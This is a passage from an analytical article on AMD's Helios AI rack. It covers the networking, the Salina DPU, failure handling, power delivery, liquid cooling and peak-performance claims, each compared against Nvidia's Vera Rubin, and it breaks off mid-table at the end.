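AMD claims the third NIC shortens AI jobs by up to 13%. The figure comes from a simulation of 8,000 MI455X GPUs (about 111 racks) training a mixture-of-experts model in FP8. Judging by the benchmark's name, the model has 4.5 trillion parameters. Each training step used 4,096 sequences of about 4,000 tokens.

A third NIC shortens transfers over the scale-out network by a third at most. To save 13% of the total time, the GPUs must have spent about 39% of it waiting for this network when they had two NICs:

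13% ÷ ⅓ = 39%.

AMD's simulation did not overlap the GPUs' main exchanges with small pieces of calculation, as programmers try to do in practice. If a program that does overlap them waits for the network only 10% of the time, the third NIC saves about 3% of the running time.

A simulation can isolate the effect of one part by keeping everything else the same, which is difficult in a real cluster. The result is therefore good evidence that network-heavy training benefits from the third NIC. However, AMD assumed ideal behavior and left out checkpoints, so the simulation cannot predict how long a job will take on real racks with failing links and unfinished software. In its launch article on Vulcano, AMD (2026) attributes the 13% to fewer retransmissions and stalls, but both simulated clusters had Vulcano NICs, so the comparison only measures the effect of the additional bandwidth.

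AMD's claim of "up to 33%" lower switching costs is weaker. Its footnote compares two networks for 32,000 GPUs, at $93 million with Vulcano and $124 million with a competitor's NIC. The saving is 25% of the competitor's price, and reaches 33% only as a share of AMD's lower price. The footnote also lists 1,500 switches at $79,587 each for the competitor, which would cost $119 million, but gives a total of $60 million. Both networks provide only 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, so the comparison leaves out the cost of connecting the third NIC.

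### What the Salina DPU does

User requests and most storage traffic enter a tray through the Salina DPU. Customers in a cloud data center share the same cables, so Salina keeps their traffic separate with virtual networks. It wraps each packet in a second packet marked with the number of the customer's network, and removes the outer packet at the other end. Salina also checks connections against a firewall that can hold millions of rules, and encrypts traffic. For remote storage, it presents drives elsewhere in the data center to the host as if they were in the tray, and handles the network protocol and compression itself.

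Without a DPU, the host CPU would have to do this work. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) reports a saving of up to 22 CPU cores per server, nearly a quarter of the 96 in a Helios tray. But the number comes from a load-balancing service at Microsoft, so it is a poor guide to what an AI server would save.

Salina has 232 P4 processors, 16 Arm cores and up to 128 GB of its own memory, according to Phoronix's *AMD Announces Pensando Salina 400 DPU & Pollara 400 Ultra Ethernet NIC*. AMD lists two 400 Gb/s ports in its product brief, but the DPU connects to the host over 16 lanes of PCIe Gen 5, which carry 512 Gb/s. The host therefore cannot use both ports at full speed, and AMD rates Salina at 400 Gb/s.

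### Moving a conversation out of HBM and back

The KV cache of a long conversation can take up more memory than a GPU has. In *Introducing ROCm™ AMD Infinity Context*, Frick and Bates (2026) write that a request with a million tokens can produce over 600 GB of cache. That is more than the 432 GB of HBM on one MI455X but less than the 1.7 TB in a Helios tray, so their claim that it exceeds the HBM of an entire MI455X node is wrong for Helios.

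Salina presents the server with a virtual storage device for KV caches. When HBM runs short, the system moves parts of the cache through this device to CPU memory, a local drive or remote storage, and loads them back when the conversation continues.

Infinity Context is AMD's software for sharing such caches between servers. When a request arrives, a cache manager looks for the matching KV cache in HBM and then in CPU memory. If the cache is in neither, the manager starts an RDMA transfer from network storage. The data bypasses CPU memory and goes straight into HBM, and the model continues from the restored state. In July 2026, AMD still listed support for Helios as "upcoming".

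On Helios, the transfer can use either of the two outside networks. Loading a 20 GB cache over the front-end network takes at least 0.4 seconds. The tray's four GPUs share that connection, and the data also has to cross the CPU. Over a GPU's own three Vulcano NICs, the same transfer takes 67 milliseconds but competes with traffic between GPUs. An operator can avoid this competition by building a separate storage network with Vulcano NICs.

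### Salina and Nvidia's BlueField-4

Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks use the newer BlueField-4 DPU, which StorageReview describes as twice as fast.

| | Salina | BlueField-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network bandwidth, each direction | 400 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s |
| General-purpose cores | 16 Arm cores | 64-core Grace CPU |
| Minimum time to load a 20 GB KV cache | 0.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| Main programming tools | P4 | C and C++, with Nvidia's DOCA software |

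AMD advertises Salina as up to 1.4 times as fast as Nvidia's older BlueField-3. AMD measured 117 million packets per second on Salina and compared this with the 80 million that Nvidia had published for BlueField-3.

The difference in bandwidth matters most to operators who often load KV caches or files over the front-end network. Helios can move some of this traffic to its faster scale-out network once the software is ready. Salina has a longer record with virtual networks and firewalls, since Microsoft, Oracle and IBM already use it. Its main services come ready-made, but customers who want to write their own need P4, which few programmers know. StorageReview expects large cloud companies to cope with P4 and ordinary businesses to find Nvidia's tools easier.

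## Handling failures and dividing the rack among users

The 12 switches of the scale-up network give every pair of GPUs 12 separate routes, which AMD relies on to keep a job running when a cable or switch fails. These routes don't help when a compute tray fails, so AMD also lets operators divide the rack into isolated groups of trays. This limits how many jobs one failure can stop.

### Why a rack must expect faults

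Shan and colleagues count 10,368 pairs of copper wires between the GPUs and the switches, two for each 200 Gb/s lane. AMD has not published a failure rate for these connections, but even very reliable parts fail often when there are this many. If each of the rack's 2,592 links failed once in 100 years on average, a rack would lose one every two weeks, and a cluster of 600 racks would lose about 43 a day.

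Brief errors are far more common than broken links. At full load, the 72 GPUs send just over a petabit (10¹⁵ bits) per second. Even if one bit in 10¹⁵ arrived wrong, the network would have to repair about one frame per second.

The trays also contain flyover cables, which carry the fastest signals above the circuit boards. Each switch tray has 1,728 of them. Shan and colleagues regard every one as a possible point of failure during assembly, and note that Nvidia removed such cables from its Vera Rubin trays after they caused trouble in earlier racks. AMD argues that the cables improve manufacturing yield and long-term reliability, because a signal weakens less in a cable than in a circuit board.

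### Failures in the scale-up network

A corrupted frame costs almost nothing, because the sender still has a copy and transmits it again.

A broken link stays broken until a technician repairs it. Each GPU has three links to each switch, so it keeps two-thirds of its bandwidth to that switch and all of its bandwidth to the other 11. In total, it loses one link of 36:

3.6 TB/s ÷ 36 = 0.1 TB/s.

The loss is this small only if the GPU spreads its data evenly over the remaining 35 links, which makes the transfer take about 3% longer. If the GPU kept sending a twelfth of its data to the affected switch, over two links instead of three, that part, and therefore the whole transfer, would take 1.5 times as long.

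According to AMD, large DMA transfers reroute automatically. For loads and stores issued by the compute units, the control software takes about a second to rebalance the traffic. If this traffic stopped completely during that second, a model that normally generates a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds would fall 40 to 100 tokens behind for each user. StorageReview mentions a "brief pause", but AMD has not specified whether the traffic stops or only slows down.

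A failed switch reduces bandwidth for all 72 GPUs, and a failed switch tray disables two switches. The GPUs can still reach one another because every remaining switch connects to all of them. The table gives the bandwidth lost, counting both directions.

| Failure | GPUs affected | Share lost | Lost per GPU | Left per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helios, one link | 1 | 1/36 (2.8%) | 0.1 TB/s | 3.5 TB/s |
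| Helios, one switch | 72 | 1/12 (8.3%) | 0.3 TB/s | 3.3 TB/s |
| Helios, one switch tray | 72 | 1/6 (16.7%) | 0.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, one switch | 72 | 1/36 (2.8%) | 0.1 TB/s | 3.5 TB/s |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, one switch tray | 72 | 1/9 (11.1%) | 0.4 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |

With one switch tray missing, the total bandwidth of a Helios rack falls from 259 to 216 TB/s, and a transfer that uses all of it takes 20% longer. The exchange in the DeepSeek-V3 example would take 39 microseconds instead of 33. A job that spends a tenth of its time on such transfers would slow down by about 2%.

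A fault at one GPU can also slow down the others. AMD points out that GPUs sharing a model can work only as fast as the slowest connection allows, so a single broken link can slow an exchange among all 72 GPUs by up to 3%.

Nvidia's rack has 36 switches in nine trays, so each switch failure removes a third as much bandwidth as in AMD's. But if every switch chip is equally likely to fail, Nvidia's rack has three times as many failures, so both racks lose the same bandwidth on average. Each failure also causes a pause and requires a repair, which favors AMD's fewer, larger switches.

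The more than 550 retimers in Helios reduce this advantage because they can fail too. According to Shan and colleagues' figures, each retimer serves about eight lanes, so a broken one would disable about four links.

### When a compute tray fails

The network cannot route around a failed compute tray, because the failure erases the memory of its four GPUs. Every job using the tray ends and must restart from its last checkpoint. If a training job saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure loses 15 minutes of work on average, or 18 GPU-hours on a full rack. ServeTheHome reports that AMD designed the network to avoid restarts where possible, because a temporary pause is better than going back to a checkpoint.

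The operator also needs a copy of the checkpoint outside the tray, because the tray's drives may be unreachable after the failure. For a trillion-parameter model, each of 18 trays has to load 778 GB, which takes at least 16 seconds over the front-end network. An inference service has no training progress to lose, but it must reload the model and recompute the KV caches of interrupted conversations.

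A job that needs all 72 GPUs can restart only after someone has repaired or replaced the failed hardware, as ServeTheHome describes. A job that needs only 64 occupies 16 trays and leaves two as spares, so the operator can restart it without waiting for the repair.

AMD lists "page retirement" among the MI455X's functions. When the GPU detects a fault in a small area of memory, it stops using that area, so a few bad memory cells do not put the whole processor out of service.

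### Dividing the rack into virtual pods

An operator can isolate any combination of the 18 compute trays as a group, which AMD calls a virtual pod, or vPod. The GPUs in a pod can use all their links to communicate with one another but cannot read the memory of GPUs in other pods. For example, a training job that needs 16 TB of GPU memory takes at least 10 trays, which leaves up to eight for inference or tests.

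Cloud providers need a strict boundary between customers. The scheduler, which assigns jobs to trays, cannot by itself stop a faulty or malicious program from reading another customer's memory. StorageReview reports that the network hardware enforces the boundary instead. A customer's virtual machine, a software-defined computer isolated from others on the same hardware, can use several GPUs in a pod. According to AMD, the virtual machine and the host's operating system do not have to trust each other.

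Pods also limit the damage from a failed compute tray. In a rack with three pods, the failure stops jobs in one pod while jobs in the other two continue. A switch failure affects every pod, because all pods share the same 12 switches. Losing a switch tray cuts scale-up bandwidth by a sixth for every customer in the rack.

Nvidia's NVL72 racks have a similar function. Operators divide the network into partitions, and a service called IMEX controls which servers can share memory.

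### Encryption and smaller shares of a GPU

A circuit in the GPU's network interface can use AES-256-GCM to encrypt data as it travels between GPUs. This standard method also reveals any tampering. StorageReview writes that the encryption works at full link speed and that customers can use their own keys. AMD's white paper describes the encryption as optional, so a customer who needs it should check that the operator has turned it on.

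A whole tray is more than many customers need. When a GPU starts up, the operator can split it into two, four or eight partitions, each with an equal share of the compute dies and the memory. The MI355X already had this option. SR-IOV, a standard that makes one device appear as several, then lets each partition serve a different virtual machine. The maximum for a rack is

72 GPUs × 8 = 576 virtual machines.

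Each partition would have one compute die, 54 GB of HBM and a peak rate of about 5 petaflops in MXFP4. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 37 GB in this format, so it would fit with 17 GB left for conversations.

The host processor makes this maximum less practical. In the reference design, 32 virtual machines would share each tray's 96 CPU cores and 1 TB of host memory, so each would get three cores and 32 GB. A tray failure would also stop all 32 machines.

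### The control software

AMD Fabric Manager sets up and monitors the scale-up network. Three copies of it run in different switch trays, using the small Ryzen processor that every switch tray has for management tasks. A distributed database keeps the copies' information consistent, so the loss of one switch tray does not stop the software, according to StorageReview. Such databases usually need a majority of their copies to be working. If AMD's does too, Fabric Manager would survive the loss of one copy but not of two.

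When the operator turns on the rack, Fabric Manager finds the GPUs and switches, and configures the network automatically. It checks the wiring of the cable cartridges for assembly mistakes and creates the virtual pods the operator has defined.

While jobs run, Fabric Manager tracks link health and GPU use. If a link fails, it coordinates rerouting, records the event and alerts the operator. Jobs usually continue after a link failure, so without the record, a rack could run for months with failed links and show no symptom except slightly slower jobs.

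A separate program, AMD Fabric OS, runs on the switch trays and detects and responds to their faults. It is based on SONiC, an open-source operating system for network switches. StorageReview reports that AMD plans to contribute its additions for UALoE to the SONiC project. HPE's Juniper QFX5252 switch tray, which has two Tomahawk 6 chips like AMD's tray, also runs SONiC, according to *204.8T of Switching Capacity per Tray in the AMD Helios AI Rack* (2026).

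Two more programs connect the network to the rest of the data center. The Rack Infrastructure Manager shows the power, temperature and condition of all 24 trays. The Cluster Controller links Helios to Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputers use to queue jobs, and to Kubernetes, which starts and restarts services across many servers. Operators can therefore manage Helios racks with the same tools they use for their other machines. Their own software can also control the networks of many racks through Fabric Manager's programming interface.

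### Evidence from running racks

The bandwidth losses in the table follow from the wiring, so they are reliable without a test. Tests are needed to establish how quickly the software reacts and whether jobs survive. AMD does not describe how it obtained its figure of about one second, and it has not published a test in which a switch failed during a large job. StorageReview shows a screenshot of Fabric Manager monitoring a Helios cluster in AMD's labs. This is evidence that the software runs on real hardware, but not that it handles failures as described.

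In July 2026, Shan and colleagues reported that as AMD increased production, it was having reliability problems with the backplane (the cables and connectors that join the trays). Their information came partly from suppliers, and AMD may have fixed the problems before it delivered racks to customers. If not, those racks will depend on rerouting more often.

As of early December 2026, none of the five customers that Su named appears to have published how often its racks fail or how many jobs it has had to restart. In November, Su described "very strong performance" on the first racks, but Kovar's report of the analyst call gives no figures for failures or uptime. That month, *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026) cited a Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems.

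## The cabinet, its power supply and its liquid cooling

AMD designed Helios so that a technician can replace a failed compute tray without shutting down the rack or draining its coolant. The tray weighs about 170 pounds (77 kg), and the rack keeps drawing more than 200 kW during the replacement. The tray's power, coolant and data connectors are all at the back and engage as it slides in.

### Open Rack Wide

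The cabinet follows Open Rack Wide (ORW), a format that Meta contributed to the Open Compute Project. Meta's *Open Hardware Is the Future of AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) introduced the specifications during the project's October 2025 summit and presented Helios as a rack built on them. The project announced its approval of the specifications on 29 April 2026 in *Delivering an Open Data Center Ecosystem for AI* (2026), after AMD had shown Helios in public twice.

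Meta submitted the ORW design and calls it its own standard. AMD says it worked with Meta on the format and was the first to adopt it. AMD's engineers may well have shaped the design.

The cabinet is 1.2 meters wide, which according to ServeTheHome is twice the width of ORv3, the Open Compute Project's standard rack. It is 1.3 meters deep and 44 open units (OU) high. An open unit is 48 mm, so the usable height is 2.1 meters.

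According to AMD's *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, earlier Open Compute racks were for general-purpose servers, and ORW adds wider trays for large groups of AI processors. A Helios compute tray is 1 OU high, so its four GPUs, host CPU, 16 memory modules and up to 12 NICs have to lie side by side. A tray half as wide would have needed roughly twice the height for the same parts. The flat arrangement lets a technician reach most parts from above once the tray is out, and leaves space for coolant hoses. At CES, Lisa Su gave serviceability, manufacturability and reliability as the reasons for the design.

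Nvidia nevertheless fits 72 GPUs into a single-wide cabinet, in a format called MGX. Its GPU has four fewer memory stacks than the MI455X, and its host CPU uses small LPDDR modules instead of full-size DDR5 ones. If Nvidia's cabinet is 60 cm wide, a one-meter row of its racks holds 120 GPUs with 35 TB of HBM. A Helios rack holds more memory than an Nvidia rack, but a one-meter row of Helios racks holds only 60 GPUs with 26 TB.

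### Trays and cable cartridges

The compute trays form two banks of nine, with the six switch trays between them. Power shelves and management equipment fill the rest of the rack's height. TechRadar reports that the rack AMD displayed in October 2025 had both at the top, and that Meta's own version had a different power layout.

Putting the switches in the middle shortens the cables. A bank of nine compute trays is 43 cm high, so each tray is at most 43 cm above or below the switches. If all 18 trays were on one side, the distance would reach 86 cm. Cable length matters because signals weaken as they travel through copper, and most of the scale-up links already need retimers. The double width keeps the banks low but lengthens the sideways cable runs, which cancels part of the gain. AMD uses copper for all these links because optical connections would cost more and use more power, according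 to ServeTheHome.

The rack's copper cables are in four preassembled cartridges at the rear of the cabinet, with connectors facing the trays. If AMD divides the rack's 10,368 wire pairs evenly, each cartridge contains 2,592. The connectors are "blind-mate", so they align themselves as a tray slides in and nobody has to plug in cables by hand. Because the cartridges are separate from the trays, a technician can replace a switch tray without disturbing the wiring of the compute trays.

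Joining so many contacts at once takes a lot of force. ServeTheHome gives 265 pounds (1.2 kilonewtons) for a compute tray and 690 pounds (3.1 kilonewtons) for a switch tray, and attributes the higher figure to the combined resistance of the power, coolant and data connectors. The data connectors probably account for most of it. A compute tray has 576 wire pairs and a switch tray has 1,728. If both trays need the same force for power and coolant, the additional 1,152 pairs account for the additional 425 pounds, or 0.37 pounds per pair. At that rate, the data connectors account for about 640 of the switch tray's 690 pounds. The switch tray has cam handles nearly as wide as the tray, according to StorageReview. These levers convert a pull on the handles into a stronger push over a shorter distance.

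Wide trays also sag, and a sagging tray could miss its connectors. In Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025), Dan Rabinovitsj, who leads hardware engineering at Meta, says a tray of 60 to 70 pounds tends to sag in the middle and needs reinforcement. He was describing racks even larger than Helios, with up to 256 AI processors, which Meta expects to need by the third quarter of 2027. But a Helios compute tray already weighs more than twice as much as the trays he described.

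### Weight on the floor

The cabinet covers 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 square meters and weighs nearly 7,000 pounds, or 3.2 tonnes. The average load on the floor beneath it is therefore

3.2 tonnes ÷ 1.56 m² = 2.0 tonnes per square meter.

AMD lists lower weight density as an advantage of the double-wide layout. This is true compared with putting the same hardware in a cabinet half as wide, which would double the load to about 4 tonnes per square meter. But AMD still warns in its data center design guide that its 72-GPU racks require special floor reinforcement. ASHRAE, the American professional society for heating and cooling engineers, describes a general shift toward higher ceilings and reinforced concrete slabs laid directly on the ground.

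Meta designed a new kind of tug to move its racks into place, and Rabinovitsj compared the mass of a rack to that of an African elephant. Meta plans to publish the tug's design through the Open Compute Project. An operator with an older building has to check every door, ramp and elevator along the rack's route.

### Nearly 5,000 amperes

StorageReview puts the rack's power draw at 225 to 245 kW, depending on the workload. The GPUs use most of it. AMD (2026) lists a maximum board power of 2,500 W for each MI455X in a brief for the July launch. That figure covers the package and the circuits around it, so 72 GPUs draw up to 180 kW. Eighteen host CPUs at 500 W add 9 kW. At the top of the range, about 56 kW remains for the switches, NICs, retimers, memory, drives and losses in power conversion.

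Power shelves in the cabinet convert the building's supply to direct current at about 50 V and feed it into a bus bar, a thick vertical conductor at the rear. Each tray clips onto this bar, so the trays don't need separate power cables. Racks used bus bars before AI systems did. Open Compute Project's *Open Rack 1.0 Specification Available Now* describes a cabinet with one to three pairs of them. Facebook, now Meta, was testing that cabinet in its data centers.

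The current is the power divided by the voltage:

225,000 W ÷ 50 V = 4,500 A

245,000 W ÷ 50 V = 4,900 A.

The higher figure is about 300 times what an ordinary 16-ampere household circuit can carry. The four GPUs in a single tray take up to 200 A. No one point on the bar has to carry the whole current if AMD feeds it from several places, but any heavily loaded section gets hot. The heat produced in a conductor equals the square of the current times the resistance. At 4,900 A, a resistance of only 10 millionths of an ohm produces

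4,900² × 0.00001 = 240 W.

AMD therefore cools the bar with liquid, which lets it carry more current than an air-cooled bar of the same thickness.

A higher voltage would deliver the same power with less current. Resistive heat is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the voltage would cut that heat to a quarter.

| Voltage | Current at 245 kW | Heat in the same conductor |
|---|---|---|
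| 50 V | 4,900 A | 100% |
| 400 V | 613 A | 1.6% |
| 800 V | 306 A | 0.4% |
| 1,500 V | 163 A | 0.1% |

A 50 V bar still works at 245 kW. But Data Center Frontier reports that Nvidia's roadmap leads to racks of several hundred kilowatts, and AMD's design guide discusses cooling for racks of 300 to 400 kW. A 400 kW rack at 50 V would need 8,000 A and would heat the same bar 2.7 times as much as Helios does. A thicker bar would heat up less, but it would take up space and add weight. The Open Compute Project has started work on direct-current distribution at up to 1,500 V for data centers.

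Engineers generally treat direct current below about 60 V as safe to touch, which simplifies work on a running rack. Higher voltages need better insulation. They also need another conversion step in or near the tray, because the chips run at around 1 V.

AMD lets operators choose how much spare power equipment to install. With N+1, the rack has one more power shelf than it needs. With N+N, it has a complete second set. In the scheme AMD calls "4 to make 3", four sources share the load and any three can carry it. For a 245 kW load, N+N requires 490 kW of installed capacity and "4 to make 3" requires 327 kW.

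If the building's power fails, capacitor banks keep the rack running long enough for an orderly shutdown, but they do not replace the building's backup supply. Writing a trillion-parameter checkpoint to the trays' drives alone takes at least 4.9 seconds, and a rack at full load would use 1.2 megajoules (0.33 kWh) in that time.

### The path of the coolant

Almost all the electricity that enters the rack becomes heat. To remove 245 kW with air that warms by 9 °C, fans would have to move about 22 cubic meters through the cabinet every second. Water can carry roughly 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. According to AMD, the Helios rack needs 385 liters of coolant per minute, or 6.4 liters per second.

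Schneider Electric, a French maker of power and cooling equipment, worked with AMD on a reference design for data centers that house Helios. Its cooling subsidiary, Motivair (2026), describes two separate loops. In the outer loop, water carries heat to dry coolers outside the building. These are large radiators with fans, and on hot days they evaporate some water to cool the incoming air. The outer loop's water returns at 36 °C to a coolant distribution unit, where a heat exchanger transfers heat to it from the inner loop's liquid without mixing the two. The inner loop supplies the racks at 40 °C. Only the inner loop reaches the racks in this design, although StorageReview writes that the rack's coolant comes "from the facility loop".

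At the back of the cabinet, a manifold (a pipe with many outlets) distributes the coolant to the trays through quick-disconnect couplings. These seal themselves when a tray is removed, so the rack doesn't have to be drained. Inside the tray, the coolant flows through narrow channels in cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the chips. It absorbs the chips' heat and returns through the manifold to the distribution unit.

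The flow determines how much the coolant warms on the way. A liter of water weighs about 1 kg, and warming 1 kg by 1 °C takes 4.18 kJ. If pure water takes all the heat, then

385 liters per minute ÷ 60 = 6.42 kg per second

245 kW ÷ (6.42 kg/s × 4.18 kJ per kg and °C) = 9.1 °C.

Coolant that enters at 40 °C would leave at about 49 °C on average across the rack, though the stream from a busy GPU can be warmer than the one from a switch. Many operators add glycol to prevent corrosion and bacterial growth, and the mixture warms slightly more than pure water. However, the liquid does not take all the heat, which reduces the temperature rise.

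Using such warm coolant saves energy because outdoor air can cool water to 36 °C in most climates without a chiller, the refrigeration machine many data centers depend on. But if a pump stopped, the water would heat up dangerously fast. At 245 kW, the rack would warm 100 liters of standing water by about 35 °C per minute. The reference design therefore puts the pumps on battery-backed power and stores enough cold water for five minutes at full cooling capacity.

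### The heat that goes into the air

Helios still needs air cooling. AMD states that liquid captures roughly 89% of the rack's heat, while the joint design with Schneider Electric assumes 84%. For a 246 kW rack, this leaves 27 kW or 39 kW for air cooling to remove. Even 27 kW is more than the full load of a 20 kW rack in Schneider Electric's example of an existing data center. An operator would be wise to plan for 39 kW, since too little air cooling could force the rack to slow down.

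The source of this heat is unclear, because ServeTheHome describes both the compute trays and the switch trays as entirely liquid cooled. The power shelves can explain only part of it. The first Open Rack's shelves were 95% efficient. At that efficiency, supplying 245 kW would produce 13 kW of waste heat, and current shelves should waste less. At least 14 kW must then come from elsewhere, probably from small components without cold plates and from warm surfaces in the trays, so ServeTheHome's description can be true of the main chips but not of all the heat.

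Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes its Rubin systems as 100% liquid cooled, with no fans and with coolant at up to 45 °C. The 5 °C difference from the Helios design is less important than it looks, because 45 °C is Nvidia's upper limit and 40 °C is the temperature Schneider Electric chose to supply. The absence of fans is a clearer advantage, because a hall with 40 Helios racks needs extra equipment to remove up to 1.6 MW of heat from the air.

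Motivair describes two ways to do this. The operator can enclose the aisle behind the racks and duct the hot air to fan walls, which are large cooling units at the edge of the room. Alternatively, a heat exchanger in each rack's rear door can cool the air before it returns to the room. The new-build design needs seven fan walls with the first method and two with the second. Schneider Electric's *10.4 MW Greenfield / 6.2 MW Retrofit* also lists chilled water as a feature of the design. The chilled water is probably for the air-cooled share, because water at 36 °C is too warm to cool room air to a normal temperature.

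### New halls and old ones

In the version for a new building, the design has up to 40 Helios racks in two groups, with 2,880 GPUs in total. Another 22 air-cooled racks hold supporting equipment. The computing equipment draws 10.44 MW, of which the Helios racks account for 94%. Each group of 20 has three coolant distribution units, one of them a spare. The two others have to remove

20 racks × 246 kW × 84% ÷ 2 = 2.1 MW each.

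Schneider Electric expects the whole facility to use 1.121 to 1.137 times as much power as the computing equipment alone, depending on location and cooling method. Cooling and power losses would add 1.3 to 1.4 MW. These ratios come from a model at full load, not from a building in operation. The design also meets Tier III, a reliability class in which operators can service any part of the power and cooling systems without turning off the computers.

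The version for an existing data center shows what Helios displaces. The operator removes three groups of 44 ordinary racks and installs one group of up to ten Helios racks with seven support racks. Four groups of ordinary racks, 176 in all, stay in place at 20 kW each. If the removed racks also drew 20 kW each, they freed

132 × 20 kW = 2,640 kW,

and the new group uses

6,150 kW − 176 × 20 kW = 2,630 kW.

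Ten Helios racks and their support equipment therefore use as much power as 132 ordinary racks. Even at double width, they take up far less floor than the racks they replace, so a hall like this one runs out of power long before it runs out of space, and the extra width matters little. Nvidia's narrower rack would have an advantage in a building with plenty of power and little room, or where a long row would make the cables between racks too long.

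The operator still has to bring in the liquid loops, the distribution units and a much larger electrical supply for each rack. The floor must also support 3.2 tonnes per cabinet. If it can't, the hall needs structural work before the first rack arrives, even if it has enough power.

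## What the 2.9 exaflops mean and what has been measured

AMD gets Helios's headline figure by multiplying the peak rate of one MI455X by the number of GPUs in the rack:

72 × 40.26 petaflops = 2,899 petaflops, or 2.9 exaflops, in MXFP4

72 × 20.13 petaflops = 1,449 petaflops, or 1.4 exaflops, in MXFP8

72 × 5.03 petaflops = 362 petaflops, or 0.36 exaflops, in 16-bit formats.

This calculation doesn't take the scale-up network into account, so 72 unconnected MI455X GPUs would have the same total. The total is also a peak rate, and according to Tom's Hardware, AMD acknowledged during the launch event that real performance is likely to be much lower.

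### Why a supercomputer's exaflops are different

AMD's 2.9 exaflops is a calculated rate for 4-bit numbers. An exascale supercomputer, by contrast, performs at least a billion billion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their measured rate while solving a very large system of linear equations.

Most of the difference comes from the number format. A 64-bit floating-point number has about 16 significant decimal digits, while a 4-bit one can only be 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 or ±6. Multiplying the significant bits of two 64-bit numbers takes 53 × 53 = 2,809 one-bit products, compared with 2 × 2 = 4 for two 4-bit numbers, so far more 4-bit multipliers fit into the same chip area.

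In 64-bit arithmetic, a Helios rack has a peak rate of only

72 × 0.005 petaflops = 0.36 petaflops,

about 8,000 times less than the headline figure. It would take roughly 2,800 racks to reach one exaflops. About 3,500 of AMD's MI430X GPUs, which have 288 teraflops each, would reach the same peak.

Programs can emulate 64-bit arithmetic on low-precision hardware by splitting each number into several shorter ones and combining their products. AMD's researchers examined 47 workload configurations from 11 scientific applications and benchmarks to see whether emulation could replace 64-bit circuits. According to Peddie, they concluded that emulation helps with some large matrix operations but increases the load on memory, and that the main physics and engineering programs still need 64-bit hardware. AMD sells such hardware, so it benefits from this conclusion.

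### Helios and Vera Rubin on paper

The table compares whole racks. Its arithmetic rates are 72 times the per-GPU figures in Tom's Hardware, except for Nvidia's inference rate, which is 72 times the 50 petaflops per GPU that Nvidia advertises. Most of the other figures come from StorageReview.

| | Helios | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Helios compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 72 | 72 | same |
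| Host CPUs | 18 | 36 | half |
| Peak 4-bit rate, dense | 2.90 exaflops (MXFP4) | 2.52 exaflops (NVFP4) | +15% |
| Peak 4-bit rate advertised for inference | 2.90 exaflops | 3.60 exaflops | −19% |
| Peak 8-bit rate | 1.45 exaflops | 1.26 exaflops | +15% |
| Peak 16-bit matrix rate | 0.36 exaflops | 0.29 exaflops | +26% |
| HBM capacity | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB | +50% |
| HBM bandwidth | 1.68 PB/s | 1.58 PB/s | +6% |
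| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 260 TB/s | 260 TB/s | same |
| Scale-out bandwidth, both directions | 43.2 TB/s | 28.8 TB/s | +50% |
| Cabinet | double-wide | single-wide | twice as wide |

At the launch, AMD claimed 15% more peak FP4 performance than "the leading competitive solution". The claim is correct for dense arithmetic, in which the hardware performs every multiplication. Nvidia states a dense rate of 35 petaflops for Rubin in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, and AMD's 40.26 petaflops is 15% more than that.

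Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops per GPU for inference, which would put its rack 24% ahead of AMD's. It attributes the higher rate to "adaptive compression" in the matrix units, so the gain depends on the data a program processes. The dense rates are a better basis for comparing the hardware because AMD's 40.26 petaflops is also a dense rate, which counts every multiplication, but neither kind of rate is enough to predict how fast a model will run.

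The AMD and Nvidia racks both have 72 GPUs, so the ratio of their compute is the same per GPU as per rack. TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* puts AMD ahead per GPU and Nvidia ahead per rack, and attributes the difference to counting by GPU or by rack. The order changes only if the GPU comparison uses Nvidia's dense rate and the rack comparison uses its inference rate. In a footnote on its product page, AMD uses the dense rate for the rack too.

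The MI455X has 2.4 times Rubin's 32-bit rate for vector operations, but Rubin is faster for 32-bit matrix operations, where Tom's Hardware lists 400 teraflops for Rubin and 315 for the MI455X. StorageReview gives the 2.4 figure without limiting it to vector operations and incorrectly writes that the MI455X leads in every format.

The second concerns memory bandwidth. AMD claimed a 6% lead in July and up to 20% in November, according to Peddie, but the MI455X's bandwidth had not changed. A 20% lead implies about 19.4 TB/s for Rubin instead of 22 TB/s, so AMD may have compared Helios with a slower configuration of Nvidia's rack. 6% is the safer figure until that configuration is known.

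### How MXFP4 and NVFP4 differ

Like MXFP4, NVFP4 adds a shared scale to each block of 4-bit values, but its blocks are smaller and its scales are finer.

| | Standard MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Values per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale for each block | a power of two | an 8-bit floating-point number |
| Additional scale for the whole table | none | one |
| Storage per value | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |

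Suppose the largest value in a block is 7.5 and another is 0.4. The largest 4-bit value is 6, so with a scale of 1, MXFP4 has to cut 7.5 down to 6. The next scale is 2, which turns 7.5 into 8 and 0.4 into 0. NVFP4 can use a scale of 1.25, which stores 7.5 exactly, as 6 × 1.25, and stores 0.4 as 0.625, which is inaccurate but closer than 0.

Smaller blocks help because one unusually large value affects the precision of only 15 others instead of 31. The whole table needs an additional scale because an 8-bit floating-point scale covers a much narrower range than a power-of-two scale.

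StorageReview concludes that an NVFP4 operation "carries more work" than an MXFP4 operation. More precisely, both perform one multiplication and one addition, but the NVFP4 result is usually closer to what a 16-bit calculation would give. A high rate in standard MXFP4 doesn't help with a model that needs NVFP4's accuracy.

Since the MI455X can also process NVFP4, a test of both GPUs in the same format is possible, but neither company has published one.

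### What AMD measured in July

At the July launch, AMD showed four performance figures and stressed that it had measured all of them on real MI455X hardware. The figures below are from StorageReview, and the shares are relative to AMD's peak rates.

| Quantity, per GPU | Measured | Peak | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
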